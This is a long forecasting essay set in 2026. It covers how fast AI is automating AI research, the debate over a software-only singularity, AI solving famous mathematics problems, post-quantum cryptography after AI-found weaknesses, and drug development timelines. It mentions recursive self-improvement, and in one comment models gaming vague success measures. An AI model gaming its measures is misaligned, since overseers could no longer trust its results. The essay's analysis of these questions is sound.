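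METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before, which is a more direct measure of speed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times and puts this speedup several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but pointed out that METR had also found that AI could not make the most important contributions to training on its own.

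OpenAI's figures are similarly uneven. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may have come from researchers delegating different tasks.

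People also still supply most of the ideas. The staff who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some staff developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), and the company recognises that a shortage of computing power or a few tasks that are hard to automate could hold it back.

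In a less encouraging outside test, researchers from Princeton and other institutions gave AI agents six days and a budget of $3,000 to answer the main research questions of two unpublished papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the original authors rejected both results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they gave the results scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data, then persisted with weaker ones. They left more than half of the budget unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach.

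AI has done better on narrower problems. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* describes a study in which automated researchers looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in a model. They could try a training method in about half an hour, measure the result and keep what worked. They improved the scores on all ten tests, and on average their best method outperformed those proposed by experienced human researchers within six hours.

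Quick, clear scores probably explain much of the difference. AI as Normal Technology notes that many other tests have also found agents making progress where success is easy to check. On present evidence, AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding which research is worth doing. If that continues, AC could arrive on schedule, but TED-AI could still come years later.

On the other hand, people may already be slowing AI down. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites an Anthropic figure that Claude is waiting for human input for about 80% of the time in its working sessions. Letting AI make more decisions would remove much of that wait, but the work would suffer if its judgement was poor. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast how far automation will go, and that an intelligence explosion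 may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### Erdil's case for 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In a debate with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he traced most of their disagreement to the "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, until it makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10% to 20% chance of this in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

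A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how they can differ so much. Suppose AI does all the research and needs a year to double its own efficiency. This doubles the AI labour available for the next doubling, but the easiest improvements have already been made, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If doubling the labour doubles the speed of research, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and ten doublings take less than four years. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If doubling the labour without adding chips makes research only 1.3 times as fast, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and ten doublings take more than twenty years.

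Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says on Astral Codex Ten that the loop could stall for lack of computing power or could accelerate rapidly. He says the outcome is uncertain because nobody has seen research done with far more talent than computing power. He puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

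Kokotajlo replied that once AI has automated AI research, rapid progress should soon remove its remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people to learn something. This doesn't fully answer Erdil, who doubts that automated research would speed up so much without more chips. Kokotajlo also accepts that the size of the speedup is uncertain.

Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median for full automation is the end of 2040, which is inside the fifteen-year window. If the yearly chance is constant, that median implies a 52% chance of full automation by the end of 2041, but only 22% by the end of 2031, the latest that a breakthrough with a ten-year lag could occur and still take effect within the window. The dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo therefore matters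 most for slow projects.

### How quickly AI spreads through the economy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues describe this as the view that even AGI might have effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and that these might arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people to adopt it. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. For example, factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to reorganise buildings and jobs around it. Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risks, made a similar point about *AI 2027*, telling The Guardian that the enormous inertia of the real world would delay any complete change in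 society.

Alexander agrees that adoption is hard, but notes that AI has so far spread faster than the personal computer in nearly every way, and that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage. A commenter on Second Thoughts thought that revenue should count for much more than anecdotes about businesses struggling to use AI. Revenue is good evidence that businesses are buying AI, but weaker evidence that they have reorganised their work around it. AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment.

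AI research may largely avoid these delays, because a developer can use a new model as soon as it works. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform. So AI could reach TED-AI while most hospitals and factories are still learning to use much older systems. TED-AI might then help them catch up, but it could not by itself change the law or make people trust it.

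Falling costs would also help AI spread, even if its abilities stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given piece of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Even a planner who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor should therefore expect today's best AI to be very cheap well before 2041.

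The AI Futures Project has done little to estimate how long the rest of the economy would take. When a reader asked how quickly AGI or superintelligence would solve problems such as curing all diseases, the team replied that it had put much less effort into those predictions because they were less relevant to decisions. Those predictions matter more than the date of AC to someone planning medical research.

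## Mathematics, where breakthroughs came earlier than forecast

Nobody can yet compare a forecast of TAI with the event, but forecasters have also predicted when AI would solve famous open problems in mathematics. In 2026, AI solved several of them, years or decades ahead of most predictions.

Most of the forecasts concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s.

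### What forecasters expected

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd, twelve years after their median for machines that outdo people at every task (HLMI). The dates don't strictly conflict, since hardly any people can solve these problems either, but respondents seem to have considered famous problems far harder than ordinary expert work.

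In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its LEAP panel for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. Assisting is easier than solving, but five specialists would have to agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports median forecasts for 2030 of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. The superforecaster in the title, Dan Mayland, gave 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

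Mayland started from the history: the seven problems had been around for about a century on average, and mathematicians had solved one. At that rate of one solution per roughly 700 problem-years, the chance of solving at least one of the other six within five years would be about 4%. His forecast was much higher, mainly because Demis Hassabis had said in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. He also thought very powerful AI was likely by 2040, and that he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it.

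He gave 2% for 2027 because of how LEAP resolves the question. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, and the institute waits at least two years after publication, so someone would have had to propose a solution by the end of 2025.

The forecasting site Metaculus set a stricter test, in which AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. In June 2026, the 17 people who had answered *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance of success before 2030.

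Todd put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%, which he now calls "woefully off". He had underestimated how fast AI would master FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers. He expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. He had also expected a bigger step from such problems to ones that need a new idea.

Mathematicians were cautious too. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, had expected no genuine advance on the Riemann hypothesis before 2050, even with help from AI, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won't Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer*. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict what happened. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

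### What AI solved in 2026

The first Millennium Prize Problem that AI solved was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, for example by speeding up without limit at some point. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, proves that it can. An internal OpenAI system found the proof in 88 hours.

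Some mathematicians objected that the proof relies on a specially designed outside force acting on the fluid. Quanta Magazine explains that the official problem allows such a force as long as it is smooth. Globes' *מאות שנות מחקר, שבוע של תגליות* reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University presented a solution that needs no outside force.

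On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which is normal for mathematics at this level. The most surprising result was the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

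The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It holds that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a research version of Claude tried to prove it in August and failed, but raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from about 42% to 67%. On 20 November, Alpöge published a full proof that he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. He chose the direction at first, but says Claude far outpaced him near the end. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime, and called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

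In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, to check whether AI had made progress on important problems beyond a few famous successes. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

### How to score the forecasts

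The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table gives each forecast two scores because the result depends so much on the question's wording. The first treats the 2026 proofs as settling the question, and the second assumes nothing meets the formal conditions in time.

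| Forecast | Probability | Score if the proofs count | Score if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayland, by 2027 | 2% | 0.96 | below 0.01 |
| Todd, by December 2027 | 7% | 0.86 | below 0.01 |
| LEAP experts, by 2030 | 20.4% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Metaculus, before 2030 | 26.5% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Mayland, by 2030 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Mayland's 2% forecast will almost certainly score well under LEAP's rules, because the Clay Institute cannot recognise a proof from September 2026 before September 2028. LEAP's 2030 forecasts could benefit in the same way, since Perelman waited seven years for the institute's decision and a similar wait would last until 2033. According to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said it had not decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann proof, because its rules predate AI.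 For planning, though, the date the proof appeared is what matters, and by that standard every forecast in the table was too low.

One event is weak evidence of whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If someone gives many events a 20% chance, about one in five should happen, and this may have been one of those. The hundreds of other results add less evidence than hundreds of independent results would, because a handful of models produced them within a few months. A forecaster who underestimated those models would have been wrong about all the problems at once. Mathematics also gets attention now because the surprise there was so large, while the same forecasters were right that GDP and employment would hardly change yet.

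How early the event came is more informative. Assuming a constant yearly chance, AI Impacts' median of 2054 implies that respondents gave AI about a 4% chance of solving such a problem by September 2026. Halving the expected wait to roughly correct for a general bias towards late dates raises this only to 8%, so even a forecaster who had made that correction would have been surprised. The error probably comes partly from that general bias and partly from something particular to mathematics.

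### Why mathematics moved first

Attempting open problems with AI is cheap. OpenAI put the total cost of solving ten open problems in August at roughly $2,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result in the October release cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a success rate of 9%. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result, including failures, was between $1,100 and $11,000, which is still very little for a problem that may have occupied experts for decades.

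The hardest problems cost much more. OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of computing on the Millennium Prize Problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. But a company can decide in an afternoon to spend that money and have an answer within the week.

A computer can also check the answers. The programming language Lean rejects a proof unless every step follows logically from accepted mathematics. Alpöge's proof originally ran to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read, and Alpöge did not understand all of it. Yet Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that by the next day, specialists had confirmed that every file passed, that the proof used no extra assumptions and that its conclusion was the Riemann hypothesis.

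The last of these checks still needs people, because a program can't tell whether someone has translated the original question correctly. Left to Solve, a website an 18-year-old student in France built in three nights, reported more than 2,600 solutions within days of its launch in November. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* points out that some were valid proofs of wrongly stated problems, and that many of the others solved problems from an encyclopedia of number sequences rather than famous ones.

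Anyone with an AI subscription can contribute to that site without a laboratory, a regulator's permission or a customer. Mayland's other forecast for LEAP was about driverless taxis, which do need such things. He expected the driverless share of American ride-hailing trips to roughly double each year, from 0.27% in late 2024 to 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. His 2027 figure was below the median expert's 7.3% because companies have to build the cars and deal with regulators city by city. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it can discharge, since they grow faster than they can be put to use.

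Even in mathematics, a result can take time to become useful. The October release included a faster way to multiply matrices, the tables of numbers on which most AI computation depends. For tables with n rows and n columns, the work grows as n^2.25, compared with n^3 for the method taught in schools. But the advantage appears only for enormous tables, and according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, nobody has found a case where the method is faster in practice.

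Many mathematicians also think that a proof is only partly successful if nobody understands it. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues had signed the letter by the time Hindustan Times published *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Researchers have since shortened the Riemann proof to 300,000 lines or fewer, and some have begun to understand it.

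### Whether AI research will follow

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research has the same advantages as mathematics, and has shortened his forecast as a result. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

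Patel responds to Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. He replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability, and that its absence matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a solution largely for the understanding it brings, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes its models better or cheaper to train. Working through thousands of possible changes would therefore be more valuable to the company than a long list of settled conjectures would be to mathematicians.

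Patel also argues that many advances in AI combine ideas that were already available. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, believes someone could have invented it two years earlier. An AI that knew all the related research and tirelessly tried combinations might find such advances sooner.

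Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Counterexamples made up 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release. Patel therefore concedes more than he needs to when he says that AI's progress has leaned towards tasks like finding counterexamples.

The main reply to Patel is that few fields have such clear tests of success, and AI research may not be one of them. In a comment, Cindy Wu argues that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel responds in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he commissioned, which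 found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training from 2019 to 2026 than better model designs did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other subjects.

Patel is right that AI research is easier to score than most work. But an experiment in AI research usually costs more than an attempt at a proof, because a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one, and the only sure test is to train the large one. Epoch AI reported in October that two models failed to match a training method that people had recently developed, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Ege Erdil doubts that research can speed up much without more chips, which applies here too. He gave 2040 as his median for full automation in a debate that Patel published a week after the Riemann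 proof. The mathematics results are a good reason to expect faster progress on well-defined parts of AI research, but they don't show how much the other parts will slow the field down.

### What should change in other forecasts

A planner can modestly raise p, the chance of TAI by the end of 2041. Suppose they had given equal weight to LEAP's 24% chance of AGI by then and to the 50% chance that follows from halving the panel's expected waits, which average to 37%. The Navier–Stokes solution was about twice as likely if waits are half as long as forecasters think (8% against 4%), so the 50% estimate should now get two thirds of the weight, raising the average to about 41%. This probably overstates the effect, since mathematics suits AI unusually well.

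The results should change forecasts more in fields that resemble mathematics. Theoretical computer science is the closest, and AI has already solved major problems there. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* suggests ranking fields by how much they rely on deduction rather than observation. Physics is partly protected because physicists need experiments to decide between two consistent theories. An OpenAI researcher tried and failed to find a realistic quantum theory of gravity using 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

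Discovery and use can also speed up by different amounts. For example, AI helps people find software flaws that they can quickly confirm by testing. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that databases of known flaws had grown much faster over the past year than databases of flaws that attackers had exploited.

For a physical product, even a very large speedup in discovery may shorten the total wait only moderately. Suppose a new material normally takes four years to discover and eight years to test, manufacture and bring to market. If AI reduced discovery to three months, the total would fall from twelve years to just over eight. For the material to reach the market by the end of 2041, work would have to start by late 2033 instead of late 2029.

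## Cryptography, where codes must be replaced before they are broken

An attack on a code can do harm as soon as someone finds it, whereas a new material may take eight years to reach the market after its discovery. Defenders may need a decade to replace a code in every system that uses it. Cryptographers have therefore spent years preparing for large quantum computers, which may be fifteen years away, and in 2026 AI gave them a second reason to hurry.

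### What a quantum computer would break

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product in a reasonable time. RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, depends on this problem, and most newer ones depend on a related problem about elliptic curves.

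In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that both problems contain a repeating pattern, and that anyone who knows the length of the repeating section can solve them. That section is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so it can process many positions in the pattern together. Shor found a way to cancel out the unhelpful results, leaving one that reveals the length. The ciphers that scramble the messages, such as AES, contain no such pattern, and longer keys should be enough to protect them.

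Public-key systems do two main jobs. Key establishment lets two computers agree on the key they will use to scramble their messages. A digital signature shows who sent a message or software update and that nobody has altered it. Someone who records a conversation today, including the part that establishes the key, could use a quantum computer years later to recover the key and read everything. Intelligence agencies already collect large amounts of data they cannot yet read, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. This practice is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore regards a future quantum computer as a threat now to organisations with very valuable long-term secrets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Agency Publishes Post-Quantum Guidance For Firms*. Signatures are less urgent in this respect,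 since an attacker gains nothing until they can forge one.

### Mosca's rule

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, turned this reasoning into a simple rule. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to switch to a new code, and z the number of years until someone can break the old one. It is already late if

x + y > z

Suppose a health authority must keep patient records secret for ten years, needs seven years to switch codes, and uses a code that will last fifteen. Ten plus seven is seventeen, so it is already two years late in starting the switch. If it started at the end of 2026, it would send its last records under the old code at the end of 2033. Those records would need to stay secret until the end of 2043, but the code would fail at the end of 2041.

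The switch is still worth making even if it is late. Records sent before the end of 2031 would stay secret for long enough, and the authority could protect the rest by switching in five years instead of seven. But if it needed twenty years of secrecy, the records it sends today would already be at risk, and switching later could not protect any copies an attacker had made.

The value of z is unknown, although the rule treats it as known. A planner can instead forecast how likely someone is to break the code within x + y years.

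### When a large quantum computer might exist

In 2015 Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that someone could break RSA with 2,048-bit keys, a common size, by 2026, and an even chance by 2031. Mosca and the physicist Marco Piani have since surveyed specialists regularly for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. The survey asks how likely it is that a quantum computer will be able to break such a key within 24 hours. In the 2025 edition, the average estimate was 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen. These are ranges because respondents choose from probability bands, and the analysts average the low and high ends separately.

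On those figures, the health authority in the example is more likely than not to be too late. An organisation that needed only three years of secrecy and seven years to switch would have a 28% to 49% chance of being too late.

The panel is small, and many of its members work on quantum computing, which may make them better informed or too hopeful. Their forecasts have also moved earlier, like those of AI researchers. The ten-year range in the 2024 edition was 19% to 34%. One reason to take the change seriously is that the estimated size of the machine needed has fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million qubits, and in 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to less than a million. Existing machines are still far smaller than that.

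### The timetable for switching

The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers but rely on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM for establishing keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Under its draft transition plan from November 2024, NIST would discourage 2,048-bit RSA and elliptic-curve keys of similar strength after 2030, and ban all quantum-vulnerable public-key systems from federal standards after 2035.

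President Trump brought some of this forward in June 2026 with Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (Federal Register, 2026). Federal agencies must switch their most valuable and sensitive systems to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The order sets no date for less important federal systems, so the change is narrower than the law firm Skadden (2026) may suggest when it describes the order as moving the previous 2035 deadline to 2030. National security systems, which include military and intelligence networks, follow separate rules.

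| Who must switch | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| US national security systems | New commercial purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US national security systems | Removal of equipment that cannot run the new codes | By 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Key establishment in the most important systems | End of 2030 |
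| British organisations | Highest-priority systems | Start of 2031 |
| US federal agencies | Signatures in the most important systems | End of 2031 |
| British organisations | All systems | 2035 |

ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* gives the rules for national security systems, and Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) gives Google's date. OpenAI and Anthropic set their date only in December.

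Post-quantum codes already protect about 70% of British internet traffic, largely because a few big companies can update browsers and websites for everyone, but private networks inside large organisations will take much longer. In LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, compares the work to fixing the Y2K bug, because it could mean changing every piece of software that communicates over the internet. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* cites a report that only 27% of companies are on course to have the necessary protection in time.

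### What was announced in December 2026

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their switch to new cryptography immediately, saying that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. On the same day, a joint statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the federal bodies responsible for cyber policy, codebreaking and protecting infrastructure, said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The two statements are compatible because an adversary can copy encrypted data now and try to decrypt it later. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that well-built encryption may be safe today, but that traffic copied now is not permanently safe.

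Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for speed. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was quite rare.

Britain confirmed the discovery the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse called it new and valid, and said it concerned algorithms in current use. He expected only national intelligence agencies, not criminals, to be able to exploit it, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

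On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the codes have. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. They have moved the deadline for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier.

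Their new date shows how quickly two young, wealthy software companies think they can move. It is a much weaker guide to how quickly a railway with thirty-year-old signalling equipment could move, but it does suggest how seriously the people who know the details take them.

### A timetable built around one cause

Officials chose dates such as 2030 and 2035 by estimating when someone might build a large quantum computer, and the specialists' survey covers only that machine. A weakness in the mathematics could shorten z without any new machine, or reduce the size of the quantum computer an attacker needs. Nobody outside the small group that has seen the December findings knows which applies. In either case, AI made the discovery while quantum computers were still too small to threaten these codes. That AI was not transformative by the definition used for p, so a planner who expected new attacks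 only once TAI arrived would have missed it.

A second cause of failure matters most in the years when the first is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers for everything but the first, that the chance of a large enough quantum computer is 60% within fifteen years and 5% within five, and that mathematical discoveries add an independent 2% chance each year of a practical break. The overall chance of a break is one minus the chance of escaping both:

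15 years: 1 − 0.40 × 0.98^15 = 70%

5 years: 1 − 0.95 × 0.98^5 = 14%

The fifteen-year figure rises by a sixth, while the five-year figure almost triples. Anyone who was counting on five quiet years before the serious work began should therefore change their plans more than someone who always treated 2041 as dangerous.

The old timetable was still useful. The NCSC has kept its dates, and CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* quotes Whitehouse as saying that the discovery, even if unexpected, was broadly within "the set of scenarios that we were contemplating". Organisations that had begun to replace their codes because of quantum computers were also better protected against a threat they hadn't forecast, because the replacements resist both threats. They were fortunate, because if AI had found a practical weakness in the replacements, following the timetable would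 have moved them to vulnerable codes.

### What switching early can cost

Moving quickly has its own risks. NCSC's *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration* set out dates in March 2025 partly to avoid rushed work that leaves security gaps. A programmer who installs a sound new code badly may leave a system easier to attack than before. Equipment that can't run the new codes needs replacing, sometimes years before it wears out. In 2024 the White House estimated that the switch would cost federal agencies about $7.1 billion by 2035, excluding national security systems.

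The replacements have also had less testing than RSA, which dates from 1977. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a post-quantum candidate that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model had helped to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, although no system in use was affected. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks this is the best time for AI to become good at finding such flaws, because organisations are still choosing and installing the new codes. HAWK supports his view, since a flaw found in 2036, after everyone had switched, would be far more expensive to fix.

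Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company now has slightly less confidence in the long-run security of lattice mathematics, but the new method of attack is purely theoretical. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM explains that the method would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to work against even the weakest versions of the standards. By comparison, guessing the 256-bit key that ML-KEM produces would take at most 2^256 attempts. In The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, points out that going back to the old codes would make no sense on this evidence, because a quantum computer could break RSA with far fewer resources.

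A hybrid protects each connection with both an old code and a new one, which reduces the danger of an untested replacement because an attacker has to break both. If the old code had a 10% chance of failing while the data still mattered and the new one an independent 5% chance, the chance of losing the data would be 0.5%. Once large quantum computers exist, only the new code gives protection, and the chance rises to 5%. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommends hybrids. In earlier guidance, the NCSC accepted them only as a temporary measure, since system owners must eventually make another change to remove the old code. After a year in which AI found weaknesses in both generations of codes, the extra work looks worthwhile for valuable secrets.

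How urgently a code needs replacing depends on what it is used for. A two-year delay in replacing a signature code does harm only if someone can break it during those two years. The same delay in protecting data that must stay secret for ten years does harm if someone copies the data and can break the code at any time in roughly the next decade. The survey put the chance of such a break at 28% to 49% from quantum computers alone. The NCSC therefore asks organisations with valuable data or critical systems to act urgently, and recommends a "measured approach" for most others.

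Signatures are less urgent to replace, except those built into hardware. A car or a power station controller may check its software updates with a code that nobody can change after it leaves the factory. If it is bought today and stays in service for twenty years, that code has to remain secure until 2046. The NSA therefore wants buyers to insist on post-quantum signatures in new equipment, with enough spare memory and processing power for later codes. An organisation that can replace a code in one year instead of seven lowers y for every future threat, whether it comes from a quantum computer, an AI or a mathematician. For the health authority, this would reduce the sum from 17 years to 11, four years below the limit.

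## Medicine and the time it takes to test a drug

An organisation can replace its codes sooner by hiring more engineers, but a company testing a drug against a slow disease has to wait for the disease to progress. Even if TAI designed a good drug on the day TAI arrived, patients might wait most of a decade to get it. Dario Amodei, who worked as a biologist before he ran Anthropic, thinks the wait could shrink to about a year. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster clinical trials, thinks better AI alone will do little to shorten it.

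### From target to approval

Drug development usually starts with a target, often a protein, whose activity researchers want to change. Chemists look for a molecule that changes it and test the best candidates in cells and animals. In Phase I, doctors give the drug to a small number of people, mainly to check its safety and find a tolerable dose. In Phase II they look for signs that it helps patients. In Phase III they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. If the drug does well, the company developing it asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to approve it.

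OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), which collects figures from published studies, puts the whole path at 12 to 15 years. In the table, the first stage's time comes from Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, and the second stage's time is roughly the rest of the 12 to 15 years.

| Stage | Usual time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
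| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | Ideas and laboratory work, which AI already speeds up |
| Other laboratory and animal tests | 1 to 3 years | How fast cells and animals respond |
| Phases I to III | 7.5 years | Recruiting patients and waiting to see what happens to them |
| The regulator's review | 10 months | Checking the evidence |

AI has had its clearest effect on the first stage. Insilico says it typically gets from a target to a molecule ready for safety tests in 12 to 18 months, which saves one to three years. Trials have become longer, from an average of 83 months in 2008 to 2013 to 90 months in 2014 to 2018. The FDA has cut its review from 27 months to 10 since 1992, so even an instant decision would now save less than a year.

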